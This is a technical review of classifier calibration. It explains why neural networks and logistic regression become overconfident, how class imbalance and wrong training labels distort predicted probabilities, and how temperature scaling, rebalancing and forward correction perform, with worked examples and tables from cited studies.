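# Overconfident classifiers, noisy and imbalanced training data, and uncertainty-aware inference

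## Confidence, calibration, label noise and class imbalance

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a card payment "fraud" or "genuine". Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and most attach a probability to each answer. Doctors, banks and engineers use that probability to decide which answers to act on and which to check, so a probability that is too high can do harm even when the classifier is as accurate as anyone could expect.

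Training data often contains wrong labels and classes that are much rarer than others, and both tend to distort these probabilities. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. Evidence combination, classically by Dempster's rule, pools several sources of information while keeping a share of belief for "I don't know". Abstention lets a classifier decline a case when support for every answer is weak, usually so that a person can look at it. Either remedy can raise an average score without helping the rare class or a small group of patients.

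### From input to predicted class

A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their total is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67. With two classes, a single logit z is enough. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the usual threshold for predicting it is 0.5.

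Softmax outputs sum to one whatever the logits are, so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 0.67 is correct. It is only the network's estimate of the posterior probability, which is the true probability of "cat" given the picture.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the perfect case as a condition: P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1. Take ten predictions, each with confidence 0.9, of which seven turn out to be right. The observed frequency is 0.7, so the classifier is overconfident at that level, with a gap of 0.2. (Ten cases are not many. A perfectly calibrated classifier would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.)

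Real predictions rarely share exactly the same confidence, so analysts group them into bins, say 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the average confidence there. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and overconfidence gives points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

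Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. If the ten predictions above were the whole test set, the ECE would be 0.2. Adding ninety predictions with confidence 0.6, of which 54 are right, would lower the ECE to 0.02, although the original ten would be as overconfident as before.

The measure has weaknesses besides its weighting by bin size. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate is biased, tending to overstate the error, and depends on the number of bins. It tends to be too high because it uses the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence, so chance deviations in either direction add to the error. For example, a calibrated classifier that makes ten predictions at 0.9 confidence gets exactly nine right only about 39% of the time, and any other result counts as a gap.

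Errors can also cancel inside a bin, as Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrate*. For example, a classifier might make twenty predictions at 0.8 confidence, ten from each of two hospitals, and get all ten right at the first hospital but only six at the second. Its overall accuracy is 16/20, or 0.8, so the bin shows no calibration gap, yet the classifier is underconfident by 0.2 at the first hospital and overconfident by 0.2 at the second. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) treats this as a general problem, because the regions where confidence is off may not match any group that someone thought to check.

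### The 2017 result and temperature scaling

In the best-known example of overconfidence, Guo and colleagues (2017) tested a WideResNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network's average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 72%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.0%, which matches the difference between those two averages. ECE can equal that difference only if the gaps between confidence and accuracy have the same sign in every bin, so the network was overconfident at practically every confidence level.

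Not all newer image models are overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested ConvNeXt on ImageNet, a large set of web photographs. The model reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4%, mostly from underconfidence.

Guo and colleagues also popularised temperature scaling, the standard fix, which divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the accuracy. An engineer chooses the T that minimises the average of −log(probability of the labelled class) on a calibration set of fresh labelled cases. Temperature scaling cut the WideResNet's ECE from 15.0% to 2.32%.

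If the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, which can happen by chance when the set is small, fitting the temperature drives confidence towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, suggest forbidding any T below 1 as a simple safeguard. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a predicted class. This is usually an advantage, but not when the predicted classes also need correcting. The method also relies on new cases resembling the calibration set. Hekler and colleagues found that it worsened the calibration of one modern network, EVA, on heavily corrupted images.

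### Overconfidence and a shift towards one class

Class imbalance means that the training set has far fewer examples of one class, the minority, than of another, the majority. It is associated with class-shifted classifiers, which give too high a probability to one particular class, whether or not they predict it. People often confuse this error with overconfidence, in which a classifier gives too high a probability to whichever class it predicts.

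Suppose a classifier doubles the odds in favour of the majority class. When the majority class has a true probability of 0.8, the classifier assigns it 0.89 and is overconfident. When the minority class has a true probability of 0.8, the classifier assigns it only 0.67 and is underconfident. No single temperature T can correct both errors, because changing T raises both confidences or lowers both. The correction has to shift the logit or the decision threshold.

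McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, observed such a shift in TabPFN, a network for tabular data that predicts from a set of labelled examples without retraining. It was well calibrated when the examples were balanced, but its probabilities shifted further towards the majority class as the minority share fell. Lowering the threshold for predicting the minority class from 0.5 to that class's share of the examples raised the lower of the two class accuracies from 0.446 to 0.729, averaged over eleven datasets and several levels of imbalance.

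The test sets were always half minority, so part of the measured shift comes from the changed class ratio. If 5% of the training cases are minority, an input equally typical of both classes should get a minority probability of 0.05 in a population with that ratio and 0.5 in the test set. A low probability for a rare class is therefore often correct.

Overall ECE can hide poorly calibrated probabilities for the minority class. In an example with 1,000 patients, 990 belong to the majority class and 10 to the minority class. The classifier predicts the minority class for 10 patients with confidence 0.90, and the majority class for the other 990 with confidence 0.99.

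| Predicted class | Patients | Confidence | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 990 | 0.99 | 982 | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| Minority | 10 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.700 |

The ECE is 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.700, or about 0.009. An error below 1% makes the classifier look excellent, even though its minority predictions are right only 20% of the time at a stated confidence of 90%. The other eight minority patients are in the top row, each with a minority probability of 0.01. Temperature scaling cannot lower the bottom row's confidence to the correct 0.2, because with two classes the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

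*h-calibration* (2025) gives the formula for classwise ECE, which bins the predicted probabilities for each class in turn, over all cases, and averages the results. In this example, classwise ECE is also 0.009, because the 990 easy cases still carry 99% of the weight. A thresholded variant, which counts only cases where the class receives a probability above some level, would reveal the 0.7 gap, as would reading the table by predicted class.

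Accuracy, at 98.4%, is no more helpful, but macro F1 is more revealing. For each class, precision is the share of predictions of that class that are right, recall is the share of its true members that the classifier finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 averages the classes' F1 scores with equal weight. Here F1 is 0.99 for the majority class and 0.20 for the minority, so macro F1 is 0.60. But F1 doesn't take confidence into account, and would be the same if the ten minority predictions had come with confidence 0.51. This is a good reason to report a calibration measure alongside F1, as *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) does with ECE and minority F1.

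Patient records show a similar contrast. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. For the model that used only health records, ECE averaged 1.42% overall but 60.35% for patients who had the condition being predicted. They interpret this as severe overconfidence on the rarer class.

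But the calculation splits patients by their true label, which is unavailable at prediction time. If a classifier gives all 1,000 patients in the example a minority probability of 0.01, it is perfectly calibrated, because ten of them are in the minority class, yet its gap among those ten is still 0.99. The 60.35% shows that patients with a condition often received low probabilities for it, but does not by itself show that those probabilities were miscalibrated.

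### Wrong labels and two kinds of uncertainty

Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class. Its effect on a classifier depends on how the errors arise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) groups the main noise models by the factors that affect the probability of a labeling error.

- Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability, below one half.
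- Class-dependent noise has one flip rate for each true class. The two rates usually have to sum to less than one, since otherwise a positive label would be no more likely on a true positive than on a true negative.
- Input-dependent noise varies from case to case. Annotators make more mistakes on blurred scans, for example, or on cases near the boundary between classes.

The literature also uses the terms "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random", but inconsistently, so the plain names are safer. Diochnos classes input-dependent noise as "noisy at random" and reserves "noisy not at random" for deliberate corruption, whereas an earlier, widely used scheme by Frénay and Verleysen classes input-dependent noise as "noisy not at random".

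Even uniform label noise affects the classes unequally when one is rare. Flipping 5% of the labels at random among the 1,000 patients gives, on average, 49.5 majority patients a minority label and 0.5 minority patients a majority label. About 59 patients then carry the minority label, but only 16% of them belong to the minority class.

Label noise also undermines recalibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) observes that standard methods assume one definite label for each case in the calibration set. These methods align confidence with those labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a classifier that is always right will appear to be right 90% of the time, and temperature scaling will lower its confidence to match.

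Label noise and overlap between classes produce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. More data of the same kind cannot remove it, although *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something new about each case can. For example, a blood test may distinguish two diseases that look identical on an X-ray. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data, so it is high for a minority class with only ten patients. A softmax probability of 0.5 can reflect either kind of uncertainty, because the training set may contain thousands of similar cases that split evenly between two classes, or nothing like the input at all.

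In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for too many concepts. Experiments discussed in *Position* (2025) also found that scores meant for aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs, supposedly an epistemic task, about as well as epistemic scores did. A method that reports "ignorance" as a separate number therefore has to show that the number tracks missing knowledge.

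### What each kind of evidence can establish

Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression, a simple classifier, is overconfident even when its form is exactly right and data are plentiful. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation (no penalty on large weights), so they also use simulations and real data to test whether the effect holds outside those conditions. Simulations are especially useful for studying calibration because the researcher sets the true probabilities and can compare the classifier's predicted probabilities with them directly, but simulated data may not resemble data from a real setting such as a hospital.

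Benchmarks, the shared datasets on which many groups test their methods, allow fair comparisons, but the rankings may not hold on other data. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues found that the more accurate new models were worse calibrated. On four medical image collections, however, convolutional networks, which combine local patterns in an image, had both the best accuracy and the best calibration. Field data such as patient records have real class ratios but also real labelling mistakes, and results from one hospital's archive may not hold at another. Literature audits, which count what published studies did, can show how often researchers rebalance their data or check calibration, but they are little help in predicting how a given classifier will behave.

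## Proofs that limited and imbalanced data inflate confidence

Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, even when the model is correct and data are plentiful. Logistic regression multiplies each of d features by a weight and adds the results to get a logit z, which the curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. Researchers often blame overconfidence on the size of neural networks, which can be large enough to fit every training label. Logistic regression is a good check on that explanation because it is much simpler.

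### The setting and the result

In their setting, each case has a feature vector x whose entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is positive with probability σ(w*·x), where w* is a fixed vector of true weights. Training on n labelled cases finds the weights ŵ that minimise the average of −log(the probability the classifier assigns to the observed label), with no penalty on large weights.

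The calibration error at level p is

Δ(p) = p − P(positive | the classifier's probability is p).

Above p = 0.5, a positive Δ means overconfidence. Results below 0.5 are the mirror image, because the two classes are interchangeable.

Bai and colleagues let the number of cases n and the number of features d grow together, with d/n approaching a small constant. The overconfidence Δ(p) then converges to a positive number at every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1. For small d/n, this limit is roughly C(p) × d/n, so doubling the number of cases about halves the overconfidence. Their formula gives C(0.9) ≈ 1.3 when the true weight vector has length 1, so with 100 cases per feature, events given a probability of 0.9 happen about 88.7% of the time.

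That error is small, and "plentiful data" here means that the number of features, d, grows along with the number of cases, n. In the textbook analysis, d stays fixed as n grows, and the calibration error is random, around 1/√n in size and about as likely to be negative as positive. Comparing 1/√n with d/n suggests that the systematic part of the error matters once d is large relative to √n. With 10,000 cases, that means well over 100 features.

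### The length and angle of the fitted weights

The proof starts from all the new cases that receive the same probability p. They share one fitted logit, z = log(p/(1 − p)), but their true logits w*·x differ. Because the features are normal, the true logits are normal as well, with

mean = (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · z and standard deviation = ‖w*‖ · sin θ,

where ‖w‖ is the length of a weight vector and θ is the angle between ŵ and w*. The actual share of positives is the average of σ over this distribution.

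Two effects pull that average below p. If ŵ is too long or points in the wrong direction, the mean true logit is closer to zero than z. The true logits also spread around their mean, and σ flattens above zero, so cases above the mean gain less probability than cases below it lose.

Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights have length 1.2, and the angle between them is 25 degrees. A predicted probability of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.20. The mean true logit at that prediction is only 1.66, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The spread of true logits around this mean lowers the average true probability to 0.83, so most of the gap comes from the lower mean logit.

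The fitted vector ŵ is too long and points in the wrong direction because every weight has estimation error. Each error is small, with variance proportional to 1/n, but across d weights they add up to an error vector whose squared length is proportional to d/n. Almost all of this error is perpendicular to w*, so it both lengthens ŵ and turns it away from w*. Fitting also stretches ŵ a little along w*.

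Pragya Sur and Emmanuel Candès had already shown that the length and angle settle at fixed values, but those values come from three equations with no closed-form solution. Bai and colleagues approximated the solution for small d/n, which let them determine the sign of Δ. When the true weights have length 1, the sideways error causes about four fifths of the shrinkage in the mean true logit.

### Conditions and a counterexample

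The theorem also requires d/n to be small enough. Simulations suggest that it is useful even when n and d are not very large. With 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 cases, the predicted and simulated calibration curves were almost identical.

Bai and colleagues also ran logistic regression on the raw pixels of five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, using 25,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, and found that the model was overconfident. Because real labels may not follow a logistic model, they then replaced them with labels drawn from the fitted model's probabilities, which made the logistic model correct by construction. The overconfidence got worse, so a badly chosen model can't be the whole explanation.

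Overconfidence is not universal, though. The same analysis covers other S-shaped curves in place of σ, each with a matching loss. The classifier is overconfident wherever the curve is flattening out, but it can be underconfident if the curve bends upwards just above zero. Bai and colleagues constructed such a curve, close to 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π. It produces underconfidence only for probabilities between 0.5 and about 0.511, so it is mainly of theoretical interest. No curve can produce underconfidence at every level above 0.5, because it has to flatten as it approaches 1.

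### Penalties and later correction

A penalty on large weights shortens ŵ, so it should reduce overconfidence, provided it doesn't turn ŵ too far from w*. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analyze the usual penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the weights. As the penalty grows, overconfidence shrinks and then turns into underconfidence.

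Engineers normally choose the penalty strength on validation data. Choosing it for the lowest loss usually gave less overconfidence than choosing it for the lowest error rate, at almost the same accuracy, although the order reversed with more data and noisier labels. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) finds that in penalised logistic regression, the penalty that gives the best calibration differs from the one that gives the best refinement, meaning the lowest loss after perfect recalibration. Since this model is easy to recalibrate, it makes sense to choose the penalty for refinement and recalibrate afterwards. In one example, this was predicted to lower the loss by 2%.

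Clarté and colleagues also generated their labels from a slightly different S-shaped curve, the probit, so that logistic regression was no longer exactly correct. Without a penalty, the calibration error at p = 0.75 levelled off at about 0.001 in one noisy setting as they added data. That error is negligible, but the mismatch in real data could be much larger.

The error depends only on length and angle, so it can also be corrected directly. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, rescale the fitted logit using the angle and average σ over the spread that the angle implies. They prove that the result is calibrated as n and d grow at comparable rates. They also prove that, if the true curve is a probit, Platt scaling (temperature scaling plus an added constant) converges to this result as the held-out set grows.

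In a test on image features from a pretrained network, Li and Sur's correction reduced the ECE from 0.124 to 0.020, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.056 with 100 held-out cases and 0.026 with 500. But they simulated the labels. They also supplied the true angle because their method of estimating it was unstable on real inputs, so Platt scaling is the more practical choice for now.

### Why a rare class suffers more

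In the setting of Bai and colleagues, both classes are equally common. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study the case where one is rare. In their model, minority cases, labelled +1, have features centred on a vector μ, and majority cases, labelled −1, have features centred on −μ. Each feature has independent normal noise with variance 1. The minority share is π, and a longer μ makes the classes easier to tell apart.

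With few enough training cases per feature, a flat boundary can separate the cases of two classes perfectly even though the class distributions overlap. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, picks the boundary with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest training case on either side. Its logit is β·x + β₀, where β is a weight vector of length 1 and β₀ is an intercept that shifts the boundary. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges to the same direction, but its weights keep growing, so its confidence approaches 1.

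On new cases, the logits of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the minority and −ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the majority, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between β and μ. These two distributions overlap, so the classifier makes mistakes. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training logits follow the same distributions, except that any logit that would fall short of the margin is moved to the margin. In effect, training pushes cases that the classifier would otherwise get wrong just far enough to be classified correctly.

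These pushes are possible because the weights can adapt to chance patterns in the training set. The squared push, averaged over all training cases, can't exceed (1 − ρ²) × d/n. This limit applies to the two classes combined, and the SVM makes the margin as large as the limit allows.

With a 15% minority, pushing every minority case by a given amount uses less than a fifth of the budget needed to push every majority case equally far. The largest margin therefore comes from a boundary that sits too close to the minority, which makes the pushes smaller for the many majority cases and larger for the few minority ones. At the optimum, the pushes add up to the same total in each class, so the average push is about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as large for the minority.

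Lyu and colleagues simulated this case with n = 10,000, d = 4,000 and a μ of length 1.75. The training logits had the predicted shape, with more than half of the minority class's bell curve cut off at the margin. Solving their limiting equations for these settings gives the following figures.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of new cases from the boundary, on the correct side | 0.67 | 1.86 |
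| Share of training cases pushed to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Average push over all training cases in the class | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 25% | 3% |

Training accuracy gives no hint of the difference between the classes.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in three real datasets, each with two classes.

| Data | Features | Training cases | Minority share |
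|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in single blood cells | 2,000 | 953 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 images, through a pretrained ResNet-18 network | 512 | 555 | 10% |
| Film reviews, through the pretrained language model BERT | 768 | 6,377 | 2% |

Truncated bell curves fitted the training logits in all three datasets, and test accuracy was worse for the minority class. This supports the shape that the theory predicts, but one dataset of each kind is not strong evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere. When the training classes are not separable, the theory predicts a milder distortion, in which training squeezes the logits towards the correct side without cutting them off.

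### Margin rebalancing moves only the intercept

Margin rebalancing requires the minority's margin to be τ times as large as the majority's. For a linear SVM on separable data, this has the same effect as moving the decision threshold after ordinary training. In any given direction, only the minority case and the majority case nearest to the other class limit the margin. The best direction is the one with the widest gap between these two cases, whatever τ is. τ only affects where the boundary lies in that gap, which is halfway across for τ = 1 and nearer the majority for larger values. So β stays the same, and β₀ rises by κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1), where κ is the original margin.

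The shift can still be worth making. Lyu and colleagues prove that choosing τ to minimize the average of the two class error rates brings β₀ to zero and makes the two rates equal. In the settings above, the best τ is about 4.4, and both error rates become 10%. Their average falls from 14% to 10%, but the overall error rate rises from 6.4% to 10.3% because the majority class, which contains most cases, is misclassified more often.

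Rebalancing matters more when the minority is extremely rare. Lyu and colleagues also consider a minority share that shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. If the classes are moderately distinct, the minority error rate approaches 100% without rebalancing, but rebalancing with a suitable τ brings both error rates towards zero. If the classes are very distinct, rebalancing is unnecessary, and if they are too similar, no choice of τ does better than guessing.

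### Calibration after rebalancing

In the simulations, calibration error still grew as the minority became rarer, even with the best τ. The formula for the limiting error shows why. After the best rebalancing, a case with logit s receives a minority probability of σ(s). The true minority share among such cases is

σ(2ρ‖μ‖ · s + log(π/(1 − π))).

The last term is the class ratio, which the best rebalancing leaves out. At s = 0 the classifier therefore gives the minority class a probability of 0.5 when its true share is π. This is the shift towards one class described earlier, here towards the minority, and it grows as π falls. Imbalance also lowers ρ, so the logits carry less information.

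The factor 2ρ‖μ‖ equals 1 only by coincidence, and in the settings above it is about 2.5. A minority prediction with s = 0.5 then has a confidence of 0.62 but is right 38% of the time, while one with s = 2 has a confidence of 0.88 and is right 97% of the time. Every majority prediction is underconfident. These figures depend on fixing the length of β at 1, which is an SVM convention. Logistic regression, whose weights keep growing, would give very different figures. The simulations therefore show that imbalance worsens the calibration of these particular probabilities, but not that it makes classifiers overconfident in general.

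Because the true share is a logistic curve in s, Platt scaling would remove the calibration error at any level of imbalance, given enough held-out cases with the right class ratio. Anyone who still wanted equal error rates could then lower the threshold to π, as McDowell and colleagues did. But Platt scaling can't restore the information lost through a lower ρ, and enough held-out minority cases may be hard to find when the minority is rare.

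Lyu and colleagues support their trends in different ways. The table also uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and the posterior error, which replaces the outcome with the posterior probability. All four rows assume the best rebalancing.

| Measure | Rises as the minority gets rarer | Rises as cases per feature fall |
|---|---|---|
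| Test error | Proved | Proved |
| Brier score | Proved | Proved |
| Posterior error | Checked numerically | Proved |
| Calibration error | Seen in simulations | Checked numerically, for minority shares up to about 25% |

The claim that imbalance worsens calibration itself has the weakest support of the eight claims. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate the classes, so it cannot replace a measure of calibration alone.

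### From linear models to deep networks

The assumption that features are normally distributed is probably the least worrying. Li and Sur repeated their simulations with features that took only the values +1 and −1, and with uniformly distributed features, and their results still held. Lyu and colleagues offer only conjectures for correlated features and for more than two classes, although they saw similar truncation with three classes, in simulated data and in CIFAR-10 images.

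The bigger gap is that a deep network learns its own features. The ResNet-18 in the image test had already learned its features from the full CIFAR-10 training set, in which every class is equally common, so imbalance could affect only the last layer. A network trained from scratch on imbalanced data may also learn poorer features for the minority, a case Lyu and colleagues leave open. Rebalancing could then change the features as well as the intercept, for better or worse, because it changes the loss.

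Networks don't always err in the direction the proofs describe, either. The ConvNeXt image model that Hekler and colleagues tested was mostly underconfident, so the proofs can't replace measuring a network's calibration. They also don't cover mislabelled training cases, which a network large enough to separate its training data can memorise along with the correctly labelled ones.

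## Analysis and experiments on wrong training labels

Wrong training labels can make a classifier underconfident if it learns how often each label occurs, or overconfident if it memorises every label. For example, if 40% of the labels on clear pictures of ten kinds of animal are each replaced at random with one of the other nine, 60% of the cat pictures still carry the label "cat", and each wrong label appears on about 4.4% of them.

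A classifier that learns these frequencies gives a new cat picture a probability of 0.6 for "cat". "Cat" is still its top class, so it is right every time but underconfident by 0.4. A classifier that memorises the training labels gives each one a probability of 1, so it is right on only 60% of the training pictures. If it treats each new picture like the most similar training picture, it is also right on about 60% of new pictures and overconfident by 0.4. The ECE is 0.4 in both cases because it ignores the direction of the error.

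The underconfident classifier is easier to repair. With clean calibration labels, a temperature of 0.5 raises its confidence from 0.6 to 0.95, although forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard would prevent this. A temperature above 1 could lower the memorising classifier's average confidence to 0.6, but its right and wrong answers would still have the same confidence.

Networks often start out underconfident and increasingly memorise their training labels as training continues. *ProSelfLC* (2022) found that before a network began to fit the wrong labels, its accuracy was far above its confidence, and the gap was larger with 40% label noise than with 20%. The length of training can therefore determine whether a network is underconfident or overconfident.

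### The noise transition matrix and forward correction

In the noise transition matrix T, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a case of true class i is labeled j. In the animal example, every diagonal entry is 0.6 and every other entry is about 0.044. Under input-dependent noise, each input can have its own matrix.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) set out forward correction for deep networks. During training, this method uses this matrix to convert the network's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the observed labels. Training minimises the negative log of the converted probability of the observed label. At prediction time, the engineer drops the matrix and uses the network's own output.

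A network that is certain a picture shows a cat now predicts the label "cat" with probability 0.6, which matches the data. If T is invertible, the classifier that minimises the corrected loss over the whole noisy population also minimises the ordinary loss over the clean population. This guarantee does not cover a network that has minimised the loss on a finite training set.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) compares these two situations. In the ideal fitted case, the network has found the population minimiser. With correction, it outputs the true posterior probabilities, so its ECE is zero and its accuracy is the best achievable. Without correction, it outputs the label frequencies, which are miscalibrated.

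In this ideal case, correction improves accuracy only for inputs where noise changes which label is most common. Uniform noise never changes this. With 40% noise and ten classes, for example, the probability of each noisy label is 0.044 + 0.556 × (the true class probability), so the order of the classes stays the same. Diochnos explains a related result for two classes, that uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers by expected error rate. Under uniform noise, forward correction therefore ideally improves calibration, not accuracy.

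### The memorised case

Suppose one cat picture is labelled "dog". Under forward correction, predicting "dog" with certainty gives a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51, and predicting "cat" with certainty gives a loss of 3.11. Without correction the loss for "cat" would be infinite, so the correction weakens the effect of the wrong label. But predicting "dog" still gives the lowest loss on this picture. Similar pictures labelled "cat" could outweigh it, but a network that can fit every picture separately can minimize the loss on all of them while still predicting "dog" for this one.

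To analyse memorisation, Feng and colleagues assume that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, with one random noisy label. Minimising the training loss then drives confidence to 1 everywhere, with or without correction, so

ECE = 1 − accuracy.

Under uniform noise, the corrected and uncorrected networks also make the same predictions. In the animal example, both have an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 0.4.

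Other noise patterns can produce stranger results. Feng and colleagues give this matrix as an example.

| True class | Labelled "bird" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

For each label, the corrected loss is lowest at the true class with the largest entry in that label's column. The network therefore predicts "bird" for cases labelled "bird" or "dog" and "dog" for cases labelled "cat", and never predicts "cat". If the three classes are equally common, correction raises accuracy from 41% to 43%, but the share of cats the network correctly identifies falls from 34% to zero. In practice, training may not reach these minima. Feng and colleagues argue that the network often gets stuck at the noisy label, because the softmax makes gradients vanish when its predictions are nearly certain.

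### Training with the true matrix

Researchers had often blamed forward correction's poor results on badly estimated transition matrices. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by supplying the true matrix. They trained PreActResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training images, for 800 passes through the data instead of their usual 120. Accuracy peaked early, then fell to the level of the uncorrected network. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) had already reported memorisation with the true matrix on CIFAR-10 at 20% uniform noise.

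The early peak was higher with correction, especially on CIFAR-100. Feng and colleagues attribute this to inputs where noise changes the most common label. Uniform noise has no such inputs, so their explanation can't hold in that case, and slower memorisation seems more likely.

They also tried to prevent the collapse by using a pretrained encoder, which is the part of the network that turns an image into features, and by using mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. In one version they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features, which makes memorisation harder. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. DivideMix is a competing method that separates labels that are probably correct from those that are probably wrong.

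| Noise | No correction | Forward correction | With frozen encoder and mixup | With trainable encoder and mixup | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 50% uniform | 79.4% | 79.8% | 87.3% | 88.8% | 94.6% |
| 80% uniform | 62.9% | 63.3% | 85.6% | 78.5% | 93.2% |
| 90% uniform | 42.7% | 42.9% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| 40% between similar classes | 85.0% | 87.2% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

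Forward correction alone barely changes accuracy under uniform noise and helps more when similar classes get confused, as expected from the ideal case. The frozen encoder is impressive at 90% noise, but on Clothing1M, a million shop images with naturally wrong labels, it reached only 61.9%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. Feng and colleagues call their versions fully competitive with methods like DivideMix. That seems generous, since DivideMix beats them in four of the five rows here and on Clothing1M.

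The table has no run that combines the pretrained encoder and mixup without correction, so much of the gain may come from those two additions. A separate test, which used a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, is more informative about correction itself. There, correction improved accuracy mainly at high noise rates and improved ECE more consistently.

### One label for every input

The proof depends on every input appearing once, with one label, but no real training set contains every input. A network's prediction for a new picture depends on how it generalises from similar ones, so in the animal example its accuracy on new pictures can be well above 60% even after it has memorised the training labels.

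The most common label is more likely to be right when each picture has more independent labels. With ties broken at random, it is right for 73% of pictures with three labels, 88% with five and 98% with ten. A model can also memorise the labels without becoming certain. For a picture with two "cat" labels and one "dog" label, the corrected loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.69.

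Feng and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of labels per image from one to ten. Forward correction's accuracy rose steadily towards that of an ideal method that keeps only the correct labels, and forward correction had a markedly lower ECE than the ideal method. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves a compatible result. Loss correction very probably beats memorising the noisy labels when an input has many of them, but it fails with substantial probability when an input has few.

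For common kinds of pictures, similar examples probably act as extra labels. An unusual picture has few similar examples, so the one-label assumption fits it better, and correction is least reliable for such pictures.

### Measured confidence under label noise

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured the change in direction on a text classifier with about 395 million parameters. They trained it on 2,818 short messages that a language model had written and labelled, then tested it on 1,065 other messages with unaltered labels.

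| Training labels changed | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10%, uniformly | 86.7% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20%, uniformly | 83.5% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40%, uniformly | 78.1% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20%, to the most easily confused option | 79.4% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

With 10% noise, the ECE was slightly lower than with clean labels, although the classifier changed from overconfident to underconfident. As uniform noise increased, mean confidence fell from 93.5% to 82.1%, 71.2% and 53.8%. Multiplying 93.5% by the share of unchanged labels (90%, 80% and 60%) gives similar values of 84%, 75% and 56%, so the classifier behaved much like one that learns label frequencies.

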